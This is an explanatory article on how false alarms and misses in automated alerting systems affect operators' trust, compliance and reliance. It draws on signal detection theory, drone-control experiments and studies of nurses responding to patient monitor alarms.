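# False Alarms and Misses in Automated Alerting: How Each Error Changes Trust and Behaviour

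## Alerting systems and their two kinds of error

An automated alerting system monitors for a particular event and gives a signal, called an alarm, when its measurements suggest that the event is present. Examples include smoke detectors, collision warnings in cars, bedside monitors in intensive care and software that flags suspicious messages. The person who receives the alarm and decides what to do is the operator. Such systems make two kinds of error, which are false alarms, when the system gives an alarm but the event is absent, and misses, when it stays silent or gives an all-clear although the event is present.

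False alarms tend to make operators slower or less willing to act on later alarms, and misses tend to make them less willing to relax while the system is silent. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined these effects for decades. Designers can often reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, so the balance they choose also influences how operators behave.

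### From evidence to alarm

A detector rarely measures the event directly. A smoke detector measures particles in the air and a collision warning uses distances and speeds, and both readings vary for reasons unrelated to a fire or a crash. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of this situation, the event is the signal and the irrelevant variation is noise. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe the usual picture as two overlapping curves along a single scale of evidence. One curve shows how strong the readings tend to be when there is only noise, and the other, further along the scale, shows how strong they tend to be when there is also a signal. A reading from the overlap could have come from either condition, so no rule can sort every case correctly.

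The detector still has to either sound an alarm or stay silent. It uses a threshold, the strength of evidence at which it sounds an alarm. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, explains that the threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no. An alarm is a hit if the event is present and a false alarm if it is absent. Silence is a miss if the event is present and a correct rejection if it is absent.

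A detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well it separates events from non-events, whatever its threshold. It is measured as the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. A d′ of 5 would mean near-perfect performance, according to *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how operators deal with unreliable alarms. Raising sensitivity takes better sensors or algorithms, whereas the threshold is a setting that a designer can change in a moment.

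### Four rates from 100 cases

Schuler works through an example with 100 cases, 40 of which contain the event.

| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| Silence | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Four rates follow from these counts, along with the overall accuracy:

- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses) = 32/40 = 0.80
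- False-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = 24/60 = 0.40
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 32/56 = 0.57
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) = 36/44 = 0.82
- Overall accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases = (32 + 36)/100 = 0.68

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate come from the columns of the table. The hit rate is the share of cases with an event that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event that set it off. PPV and NPV come from the rows. PPV is the probability that an event is present when the alarm sounds, and NPV is the probability that no event is present when it is silent. This alarm has a hit rate of 80%, but its PPV is only 57%.

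Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, associates the column figures with developers, who test a system on cases with known answers, and the row figures with operators, who know only whether the system has raised an alarm. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that operators can estimate PPV and NPV fairly well from experience, but not the underlying technical rates. The predictive values are therefore more useful for explaining what operators do.

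### Moving the threshold

Sensitivity (d′), calculated from Schuler's counts, is about 1.09. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The hit rate of 0.80 gives 0.84 and the false-alarm rate of 0.40 gives −0.25, so d′ = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09.

Suppose a designer keeps this detector and these 100 cases and changes only the threshold. If both curves are normal and equally wide, the counts are roughly as follows, with Schuler's example in the middle row.

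| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 23 | 6 | 54 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Middle | 32 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Low | 37 | 3 | 39 | 21 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold leaves more of both the signal curve and the noise curve above it, so the detector catches more events but also raises more false alarms. Between the high setting and the low one, misses fall from 23 to 3 while false alarms rise from 6 to 39. The predictive value of an alarm falls, while that of silence rises. Accuracy is a poor guide to which setting is best because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. It is highest at the high threshold, even though the detector misses more than half of the events there.

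Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested this contrast in two experiments. Student pilots flew a simulated tracking task while a traffic display warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. Each run contained 80 aircraft, 46 of them on a conflicting course. In the first experiment, the two-level version of the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms. The second experiment used a lower threshold, and the alert made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The hit rate rose from 0.78 to 0.91 and the false-alarm rate from 0.29 to 0.47, while sensitivity stayed about the same.

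Both versions were right 75% of the time. A single reliability figure would therefore have hidden the difference between a system with balanced errors and an alarm-prone one, meaning a system whose errors are mostly false alarms. (A miss-prone system is the reverse.)

To reduce both errors at once, a designer has to raise sensitivity, d′. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models people and automated checkers searching for errors, gives the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate as Φ(a − d′), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a is the distance of the threshold above the noise peak, in standard deviations. For Schuler's detector, a is 0.25 and the miss rate is Φ(0.25 − 1.09), or 0.20. Doubling d′ would bring it below 0.03 with no extra false alarms. In the paper's model, d′ grows with the square root of the precision of the evidence. A more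 capable inspector, further inspection steps or a better automated checker can each increase that precision. The calculation has to limit false alarms because a checker could otherwise catch every error by rejecting everything.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

The examples so far had an event in at least 40% of cases. This share, called the base rate, is usually far lower outside the laboratory, and it affects how likely an alarm is to be correct even when the detector stays the same. Manzey and colleagues showed this with a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm system checked containers of finished product. They kept the system's hit rate at 0.8 and its false-alarm rate at 0.4, as in Schuler's example, and varied only the share of faulty containers. The table gives their base rates and predictive values, with the error counts that follow from them.

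| Base rate | PPV | NPV | Misses per 100 cases | False alarms per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1 | 38 |
| 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 4 | 33 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 7 | 27 |
| 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 11 | 18 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 16 | 8 |

An alarm multiplies the odds that an event is present by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 2 for this detector. If 5 in 100 cases contain the event, an alarm raises the odds from 5:95 to 10:95, a probability of about 0.1. If 81 in 100 contain it, an alarm raises the odds from 81:19 to 162:19, a probability of about 0.9. The alarm provides the same evidence in both settings, and the probabilities differ because the base rates do. The base rate also affects which error is more common. At this threshold, the detector produces more false alarms than misses until about two-thirds of cases are events, and more misses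 than false alarms beyond that.

Most dangers that people want warning of are about as rare as those at the top of the table, or much rarer. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argue in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that only a small proportion of collision alarms in cars would be true because collisions are so uncommon, even though engineers had developed sensitive systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

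Cazares gives a worked example with a much better detector than the one in the chemical plant. An imaginary cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It catches 90 of the 100 and raises a false alarm on only 5% of the 10,000 harmless items, or 500 of them. The operator therefore faces 590 alarms, of which 90 are true, a PPV of 0.15. For half the alarms to be true, the scanner could raise no more than 90 false alarms. For nine in ten to be true, it could raise no more than 10, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

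Cazares's remedy is to send the 590 suspect items through a second, more expensive scanner. It catches 98% of the explosives that reach it, and its false-alarm rate is 4%, only slightly better than the first scanner's. Its PPV is nevertheless 0.81, mainly because the first scanner has already raised the base rate from 1% to 15%. However, the second scanner misses two explosives that the first one caught, bringing the total missed to 12 in 100.

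False alarms are a bigger problem when a system screens a whole population. According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), flags start to lose their value once the expected number of innocent people flagged is comparable to the number of true targets flagged. If there are ten targets in a population of a million, a system with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand will flag about a thousand innocent people and at most ten targets. Stricter criteria help, but past a certain point they also exclude targets.

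Continuous monitoring also multiplies false alarms, because every moment is another opportunity for error. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a driving aid that uses sound to detect hazards hidden from view. Its designers capped the false-alarm rate at 1%, 2% or 5% of the short windows of sound in hazard-free recordings, and measured 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour, respectively. Even with the 1% cap, there was roughly one false alarm a minute. These hourly rates were extrapolated from about 6, 11 and 27 alarms, because the recordings held barely six minutes of hazard-free driving.

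### Why designers set thresholds low

Designers of safety systems usually set low thresholds, even though a high threshold would raise PPV when events are rare. Wiczorek and Meyer describe a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation sets off an alarm, in order to miss as few critical events as possible. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), they note that most decision aids are alarm-prone for this reason. Wickens and Colcombe report that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the conflict alarms may be false.

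Designers usually justify false alarms on the grounds that a miss does more harm. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) weights each error by its severity and suggests, as an example, that an unnoticed collision might be ten times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, an alarm is worth sounding whenever the chance of a collision exceeds one in eleven. Using this ratio therefore means accepting that most alarms near the threshold will be false.

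Some low thresholds are set without such a calculation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, identify false alarms as a common reason people stop using automation, and trace many of these alarms to designers who ignored the base rate when they set the trade-off between the two errors. The calculation also has a weakness, because it treats each false alarm as a fixed loss and assumes that the operator will respond to the next alarm as before.

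### Trust and dependence

An alerting system's errors can change an operator's trust in it, which is an attitude, and their dependence on it, which is a behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They place trust in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides dependence but does not determine it, because circumstances often prevent operators from using a system they trust. They may have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves.

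*Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, notes that the other definition of trust researchers cite most comes from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define it as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The paper connects the two definitions by proposing that people form this intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive.

Researchers measure trust and dependence differently. In their 2019 study, Wiczorek and Meyer asked participants to rate on a five-point scale how much they trusted an alarm system for sorting faulty products. They estimated dependence from the participants' decisions, using how far a red or green cue shifted the point at which people were prepared to call a product faulty. A drop in the trust ratings alone would not be evidence that anyone had begun to ignore alarms.

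Schuler, following earlier work by Joachim Meyer, divides dependence on an alerting system into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as an alarm suggests when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precaution while the system is silent.

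## Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer first suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001). In the paper's experiment, students looked for a visual signal in a simulated production task, aided by a two-state warning indicator. They partly adjusted to the warnings' validity, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout. Meyer developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), which analyses how people should and do respond to warning systems.

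Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, describe a highly compliant operator as one who drops other work as soon as an alarm sounds, and a reliant operator as one who gives other tasks full attention until an alarm sounds. People can do one without the other. For example, a nurse might hurry to every alarm but still check on patients whose monitors are silent, because the monitors have missed problems before.

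### What a rational operator would do

Suppose an operator has no information except the system's output, and can either act or do nothing. Leaving an event unhandled is worse than handling it by an amount M, and acting when there is no event is worse than doing nothing by an amount F.

When the alarm sounds, the probability of an event is PPV. Ignoring the alarm therefore has an expected cost of PPV × M, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − PPV) × F. Acting is cheaper when PPV × M > (1 − PPV) × F, which rearranges to:

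PPV > F / (F + M)

When the system is silent, the probability of an event is 1 − NPV. Staying passive has an expected cost of (1 − NPV) × M, and taking action has an expected cost of NPV × F. Staying passive is cheaper when:

NPV > M / (F + M)

The two thresholds add up to 1 because both follow from the same rule, which is to act whenever the probability of an event exceeds F/(F + M). As M grows, an operator should act on less certain alarms and be more certain before relying on silence.

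Schuler's example detector, with a PPV of 0.57 and an NPV of 0.82, illustrates this. Suppose it monitors a pump, where running the pump with a fault costs $300 and stopping a healthy pump costs $100. The operator should then act on alarms if PPV is above 0.25 and leave the pump running when there is no alarm if NPV is above 0.75. This detector meets both conditions. After an alarm, stopping the pump costs $43 on average and ignoring the alarm costs $171. When there is no alarm, leaving the pump running costs $55 on average and stopping it costs $82. The operator should therefore follow the system every time, even though 43% of its alarms are false and a fault is present nearly one in five times that it is silent.

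With other costs, the same detector calls for different behaviour.

| M relative to F | Act on alarms if PPV exceeds | Stay passive if NPV exceeds | Best response to this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Never act, even after an alarm |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Act on alarms, stay passive in silence |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | Always act, even in silence |

The alarm is useful only if an unhandled event does between 0.75 and 4.5 times as much harm as a needless action. Outside that range, the operator should do the same thing whether or not the alarm sounds. An operator who ignores every alarm, or who never relaxes when it is silent, may therefore be right.

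Schuler's equivalent threshold for alarms also counts the benefits of correct responses. Here, F is the value of a correct rejection plus the cost of a false alarm, and M is the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss. Schuler also allows a third option, checking the evidence before deciding, which can be the best choice when PPV is neither very high nor very low.

Operators often have some evidence of their own. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use the standard rule from signal detection theory for this case. The operator compares how likely the evidence would be with and without an event, and acts if the ratio exceeds a criterion, β. With the costs written as F and M, the best criterion is:

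β = (1 − p)/p × F/M

Here p is the probability of an event before the operator considers their own evidence. It equals PPV after an alarm and 1 − NPV when there is no alarm. If the operator's own evidence is neutral, the ratio is 1 and the rule reduces to the two thresholds above.

In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, and 40% of the items were. A correct answer earned one point, rejecting an intact item lost one and accepting a defective item lost two. F was therefore 2 and M was 3, and the best criterion without an aid was 1. One of the two aids had a PPV of 0.60 and an NPV of 0.77. With this aid, the formula gives a best criterion of 0.44 after a red signal and about 2.2 after a green one. Students should have needed much less evidence of a defect to reject an item after a red signal than after a green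 one.

Only the positive predictive value (PPV) affects the user's decision after an alarm, and only the negative predictive value (NPV) affects the decision when there is no alarm. Meyer's analysis therefore implies that compliance should depend only on PPV and reliance only on NPV, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012).

Researchers often shorten this to the claim that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. This is only roughly equivalent, because either error can change both predictive values. Suppose false alarms in Schuler's example double from 24 to 48 while misses stay at 8. PPV falls from 0.57 to 0.40, and NPV falls from 0.82 to 0.60 because there are fewer silences and 8 of them are still misses. With the pump's costs, the operator should still act on every alarm but should no longer rely on silence.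 A clean test of Meyer's prediction therefore has to hold one predictive value constant while varying the other. One way is to remove all misses, which keeps NPV at 1 however many false alarms there are.

### How researchers measure compliance and reliance

The simplest measures of compliance are the share of alarms that people act on and the time they take to do so. Both can be misleading if people can see the evidence for themselves. In an experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), participants watched a gauge with the help of an alarm that gave many false alarms and no misses. They reported a fault after 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones. The alarm sounded the same in both cases, so they must have been using the gauge too, and their rate of agreement with the alarm reflected their own judgement as well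 as their compliance.

Schuler avoids this problem by counting only "blind" responses, in which people follow the system without checking. This requires a task in which researchers can see when participants check, for example because they have to switch to another screen to do so.

Reliance is harder to observe because it consists of doing nothing. Researchers usually give participants a second task and measure how well they do it while the system is silent. Dixon and colleagues asked participants to follow a moving target with a joystick, and counted errors only from the start of each trial until the first fault or alarm. Higher error in that period suggested that people were watching the gauge instead of leaving it to the alarm. In 2005, Wickens, Dixon and their co-authors also recorded eye movements. They measured reliance by how long pilots spent looking at the gauges during silence,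 and compliance by how long pilots took to first look at the gauges after an alarm.

A different approach is to measure how far the system shifts the operator's own threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues asked 60 students to decide whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3. In some blocks a red or green cue came first, and in others the students worked unaided. For each condition, the researchers calculated the threshold, c, from the students' hit and false-alarm rates:

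c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower c means a person is more willing to report a target. Compliance is the unaided c minus the c after a red cue, and reliance is the c after a green cue minus the unaided c.

For example, an unaided person with a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31 has a c of 0. If the rates rise to 0.84 and 0.50 after red cues, c falls to −0.5 and compliance is 0.5. If they drop to 0.50 and 0.16 after green cues, c rises to 0.5 and reliance is 0.5. A score of 0 on either measure would mean the cue made no difference. Comparing people with their own unaided work shows how much they depend on a system, whereas a raw agreement rate may be high simply because the person and the system are both right.

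Douer and Meyer used a related measure, the distance between a person's cutoffs after red and green signals, and compared it with the best possible (ideal) distance. When the students could judge the rectangles well but had the weaker aid, the observed and ideal distances were both 0.7 standard deviations. When students who judged poorly had the better aid, the ideal distance was 3.9 but the observed distance was 2.0. These students gave it too little weight, and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the aid every time.

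### The drone-control experiments

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested whether false alarms and misses had separate effects on people flying a simulated drone. Pilots steered it through waypoints, searched for targets on the ground, and watched four gauges for system faults. A sound alerted them when the automation detected a fault. The gauges had green and red zones, so checking them took little thought.

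Schuler describes four conditions from this work, with different participants in each. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right 67% of the time, one with five false alarms and the other with five misses. Pilots whose system gave false alarms did worse at dealing with faults, while those whose system missed faults did worse at their other tasks. As Meyer's distinction predicts, false alarms made pilots less responsive to alarms, and misses drew their attention away from flying and searching.

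The separation was less complete than this summary suggests. According to Dixon and colleagues, more misses affected only the measures of reliance, but more false alarms appeared to affect both compliance and reliance. The study could not settle whether the effect of false alarms on reliance was real, because its measures of the other tasks were too insensitive and its statistical power was too low.

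Wickens and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 39 student pilots and added eye tracking. Ten 30-second faults occurred during the flights. The alarm-prone system produced three false alarms and one miss, while the miss-prone system produced three misses and one false alarm.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
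| Time to respond to a fault, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Ground targets detected, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The time to first look is the delay between the alarm, or the fault in the group without an alarm, and a pilot's first look at the gauges. This measure gives the clearest support for Meyer's prediction about compliance. Pilots with the miss-prone system looked as promptly as those with a perfect alarm, so misses did not slow their response. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone system took about four times as long.

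The evidence on reliance is weaker. Pilots with the miss-prone system found the fewest ground targets, but the differences between groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.10). Eye tracking also showed that pilots with the alarm-prone system watched the gauges more than those with a perfect alarm did, an early sign that false alarms can reduce reliance.

The large differences in fault detection appeared only when an alarm occurred during demanding work. When pilots were not busy inspecting targets, every group detected every fault.

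The alarms in the two imperfect systems differed less in reliability than the pilots' reactions might suggest. By the counts above, PPV was 0.75 in the alarm-prone system (9 true alarms out of 12) and 0.88 in the miss-prone one (7 out of 8). The researchers had told pilots beforehand whether to expect more false alarms or more misses, so the difference in behaviour may reflect that warning as well as the few errors each pilot experienced.

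### Evidence from 22 studies

Schuler tested the relationship by combining results from 22 studies published between 1996 and 2021. In all of them, participants did at least two tasks at once and had an imperfect system to help with one. Schuler modelled how often people followed alarms without checking at different PPVs, and how often they trusted silence without checking at different NPVs.

| | Alarms | Silence |
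|---|---|---|
| Articles with data on unchecked responses | 12 | 9 |
| Data points | 93 | 82 |
| Average rate of following without checking | 44% | 60% |
| Slope of following on PPV or NPV | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Slope of checking on PPV or NPV | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| Point where following overtakes checking | about 70% | about 60% |

A slope of 0.74 means that when PPV is 10 percentage points higher, the share of alarms people follow without checking is about 7.4 points higher. The corresponding figure for NPV and silence is 8.9 points. Both relationships were statistically significant, so people respond to how often alarms and silences are correct.

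Under the rational rule, by contrast, an operator for whom the consequences of each error are fixed should ignore all alarms when the PPV is below a certain threshold and act on all of them when it is above. The gradual slope does not prove that individuals break this rule, because the studies used different tasks and payoffs, and averaging people who each switch at a different point would also produce a gradual slope.

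For the same reason, the 70% and 60% figures should be read as the points where the fitted lines for following and checking cross, not as general standards for a good alarm. The data on checking came from only three articles for alarms and two for silence. Schuler notes that the figures are close to an earlier estimate by Wickens and Dixon (2007), who found that automation less than about 70% reliable left people worse off than no automation. Schuler takes this as a sign that people check when they should. But the earlier estimate concerned overall reliability, not PPV or NPV, and the best point to stop checking also depends on how serious the errors are and how much time and effort checking takes.

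The slopes for alarms and silence did not differ significantly (p = 0.37), but with so few articles, a real difference is still possible. Even if the slopes were equal, a false alarm and a miss could have different effects. If a system gives 50 alarms and is silent 950 times, five false alarms lower PPV by 10 percentage points, whereas five misses lower NPV by only about half a point. Given Schuler's slopes, compliance would fall by about 7 points and reliance by about half a point.

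A straight-line relationship may, however, understate how people react to misses when NPV is already high. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which unchecked compliance fell by roughly 25% when PPV dropped from 90% to 70%, while unchecked reliance fell by the same amount when NPV dropped only from 98% to 93%.

The meta-analysis also cannot show whether compliance and reliance are independent. Schuler related compliance only to PPV and reliance only to NPV, so the models could not detect an effect of PPV on reliance or of NPV on compliance. Such effects could also distort the slopes. When researchers vary the base rate, as Manzey and colleagues did in their chemical-plant study, PPV rises as NPV falls. When they improve the detector's sensitivity, both tend to rise. If a low PPV also makes people rely less on silence, studies that vary the base rate will understate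 the effect of NPV on reliance, and studies that vary sensitivity will overstate it.

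## How repeated false alarms weaken the response to true ones

Researchers call the fall in compliance that follows false alarms the cry-wolf effect, after the fable in which neighbours stop answering a shepherd boy's false alarms. Operators may respond to the next alarm slowly, partially or not at all. This does no harm and may save time if that alarm is also false, but it can be disastrous if the alarm is true, and operators usually cannot tell which it is from the sound.

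### From cancelled threats to automated alarms

In the experiments behind *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock, cancelled it, and then warned them again. They reacted with less fear to the later warning, and Breznitz named this drop the false alarm effect. Other experiments in the series varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, gave participants ways to protect themselves, and tested whether explaining a false alarm could restore the credibility of the next warning.

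Research on automated alarms adopted the idea but mostly measures behaviour rather than fear. One explanation for the weaker response is that operators learn how often an alarm is right and adjust to it. The other is that they become desensitised to a sound they hear all day, whether or not it is right. Hospital staff usually call the problem alarm fatigue. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses describes it in terms of desensitisation, defining it as a sensory overload that leaves staff less aware of alarms and less responsive to them (cited in Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*).

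The accounts lead to different predictions. If operators learn, they should still respond quickly to the kinds of alarm that have proved reliable. If they become desensitised, they should respond more slowly to alarms in general.

### How one false alarm affects the next response

The learning account follows from the rule for a rational operator. When an operator stops other work to answer an alarm and finds nothing wrong, their estimate of PPV falls, and so does the expected benefit of responding next time. Once the estimate is below F/(F + M), where F is the loss from a needless response and M the loss from leaving an event unhandled, ignoring the alarm has a lower expected loss than answering it.

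Suppose an operator estimates PPV as the share of remembered alarms that were true. If three of four remembered alarms were true, the estimate is 0.75. If M is three times F, the operator should respond while the estimate is above 0.25. Eight false alarms in a row bring it down to 3/12, or 0.25, and a ninth takes it below. If M is ten times F, the threshold is 1/11, and the estimate falls below it only after thirty false alarms in a row.

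Experience slows this process. An operator who remembers 1,000 alarms, 750 of them true, would lower the estimate only from 0.75 to 0.74 after nine more false ones. A few hours of false alarms should therefore lower a newcomer's estimate much more than that of someone who has worked with the system for years.

F also includes the work that the operator has to drop. If the operator is so busy that F doubles while M stays the same, the required PPV in the first example rises from 0.25 to 0.40. A more dangerous event raises M, which lowers the required PPV. Operators can also compromise by finishing what they are doing before they respond, which disrupts their work less than responding immediately and does less harm than ignoring a real event. We would expect slow responses when it is unclear whether an alarm is worth answering.

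Operators' response to alarms may take longer to recover than it took to weaken. Operators who have stopped responding may no longer find out which alarms were true, so they can keep ignoring a system after its designers have improved it.

### Laboratory tests

Getty and colleagues gave participants a tracking task and interrupted it with warnings of varying PPV. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings, so participants had to give up some of one for the other. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants mostly responded quickly at PPVs of 0.39 and above, but shifted clearly to slow responses at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

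At middle-to-low PPVs, response times were bimodal, clustering at fast and slow with few in between, so an average would represent few of the actual responses. Getty and colleagues judged participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties on offer. By the rule above, switching at a PPV somewhere between 0.25 and 0.39 is right if neglecting a true warning is roughly 1.6 to 3 times as bad as a needless interruption, and the right switching point changes with that ratio.

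In the dissertation *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on two computer tasks while alarms of low, medium or high urgency interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true, a habit known as probability matching. The difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm also changed how often, how fast and how accurately students responded. These effects were statistically significant but modest, so the alarm's record still mattered when difficulty and urgency changed.

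In four experiments with 256 participants in all, Manzey and colleagues found that information about individual alarms made a much larger difference. When participants couldn't check an alarm, most of them left a significant number unanswered if half or fewer of the alarms were true (a PPV of 0.5 or less). When they could look at the underlying data, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller, even if checking took more effort, although the extra workload of another concurrent task did change the result. They also cite an experiment by Bustamante (2005) in which such information helped people tell true alarms from false ones at a PPV of only 0.18.

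Much of the effect in the laboratory may therefore occur because people have no information except the alarm. They cannot tell true alarms from false ones, so they can only choose whether to respond to alarms in general.

### Nurses and patient monitors

The cry-wolf effect has caused the most concern in hospitals. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or one every 105 seconds. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. Yet there was little direct evidence that exposure to useless alarms slowed anyone's response.

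In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) looked for evidence that nonactionable alarms slow nurses' responses at a children's hospital. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in each patient's room. They classed an alarm as valid if it correctly reflected the patient's condition, and as actionable if it was valid and also led to, or should have led to, an intervention or consultation. An alarm set off by a brief, harmless rise in heart rate is valid but not actionable. It is a nuisance alarm, meaning that it correctly detects its trigger but the operator does not need it.

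Separating false alarms from nuisance alarms, which are valid but not actionable, shows that the two units had different problems. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms for clinical conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable, so most of the useless ones were nuisance alarms. On the general ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable, so most of the useless ones were false.

The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician there. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times in minutes.

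| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: 75% answered within | Intensive care: modelled time | Ward: median | Ward: 75% answered within | Ward: modelled time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled times rise steadily with exposure in both units. The lowest-exposure group differed statistically significantly from each of the others, but the upper two did not differ significantly from each other. The observed times on the ward follow a less regular pattern. Nurses with the heaviest exposure answered half the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than nurses with the lightest exposure, but left a quarter of them for almost an hour or longer. As in the experiment by Getty and colleagues,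 some responses were quick and others very slow, which an average does not show.

These figures do not prove that the earlier alarms caused the delays. The sample was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or for the patients' age and illness, and a busy nurse with a restless child might be slow for other reasons. Slow responses could also cause more alarms, because a loose sensor will set off more of them if a nurse is slow to reattach it. The nurses also knew about the cameras, although only four of the 36 said this had made them respond faster.

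The team's larger 2017 study could adjust for more of these factors. It used 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*). Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the main comparisons.

| Faster | Minutes | Slower | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Alarm for any other condition | 10.4 |
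| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | They had not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. That weakens the earlier finding considerably, though it doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the study were actionable, so nearly every nurse must have learned long before filming began that most alarms need no action. Another 50 or 80 nonactionable alarms would barely change an expectation formed over thousands. The faster responses of new nurses fit this explanation, but new nurses may also be more anxious or less able to judge which alarms can wait.

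Other results are evidence against general desensitisation. Nurses reached lethal-rhythm alarms almost nine times as fast as other alarms, and they responded much faster to patients who had already had an alarm that needed intervention. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which suggests that they were good at predicting which alarms mattered. With only 50 such alarms, however, the average could hide a few dangerous delays.

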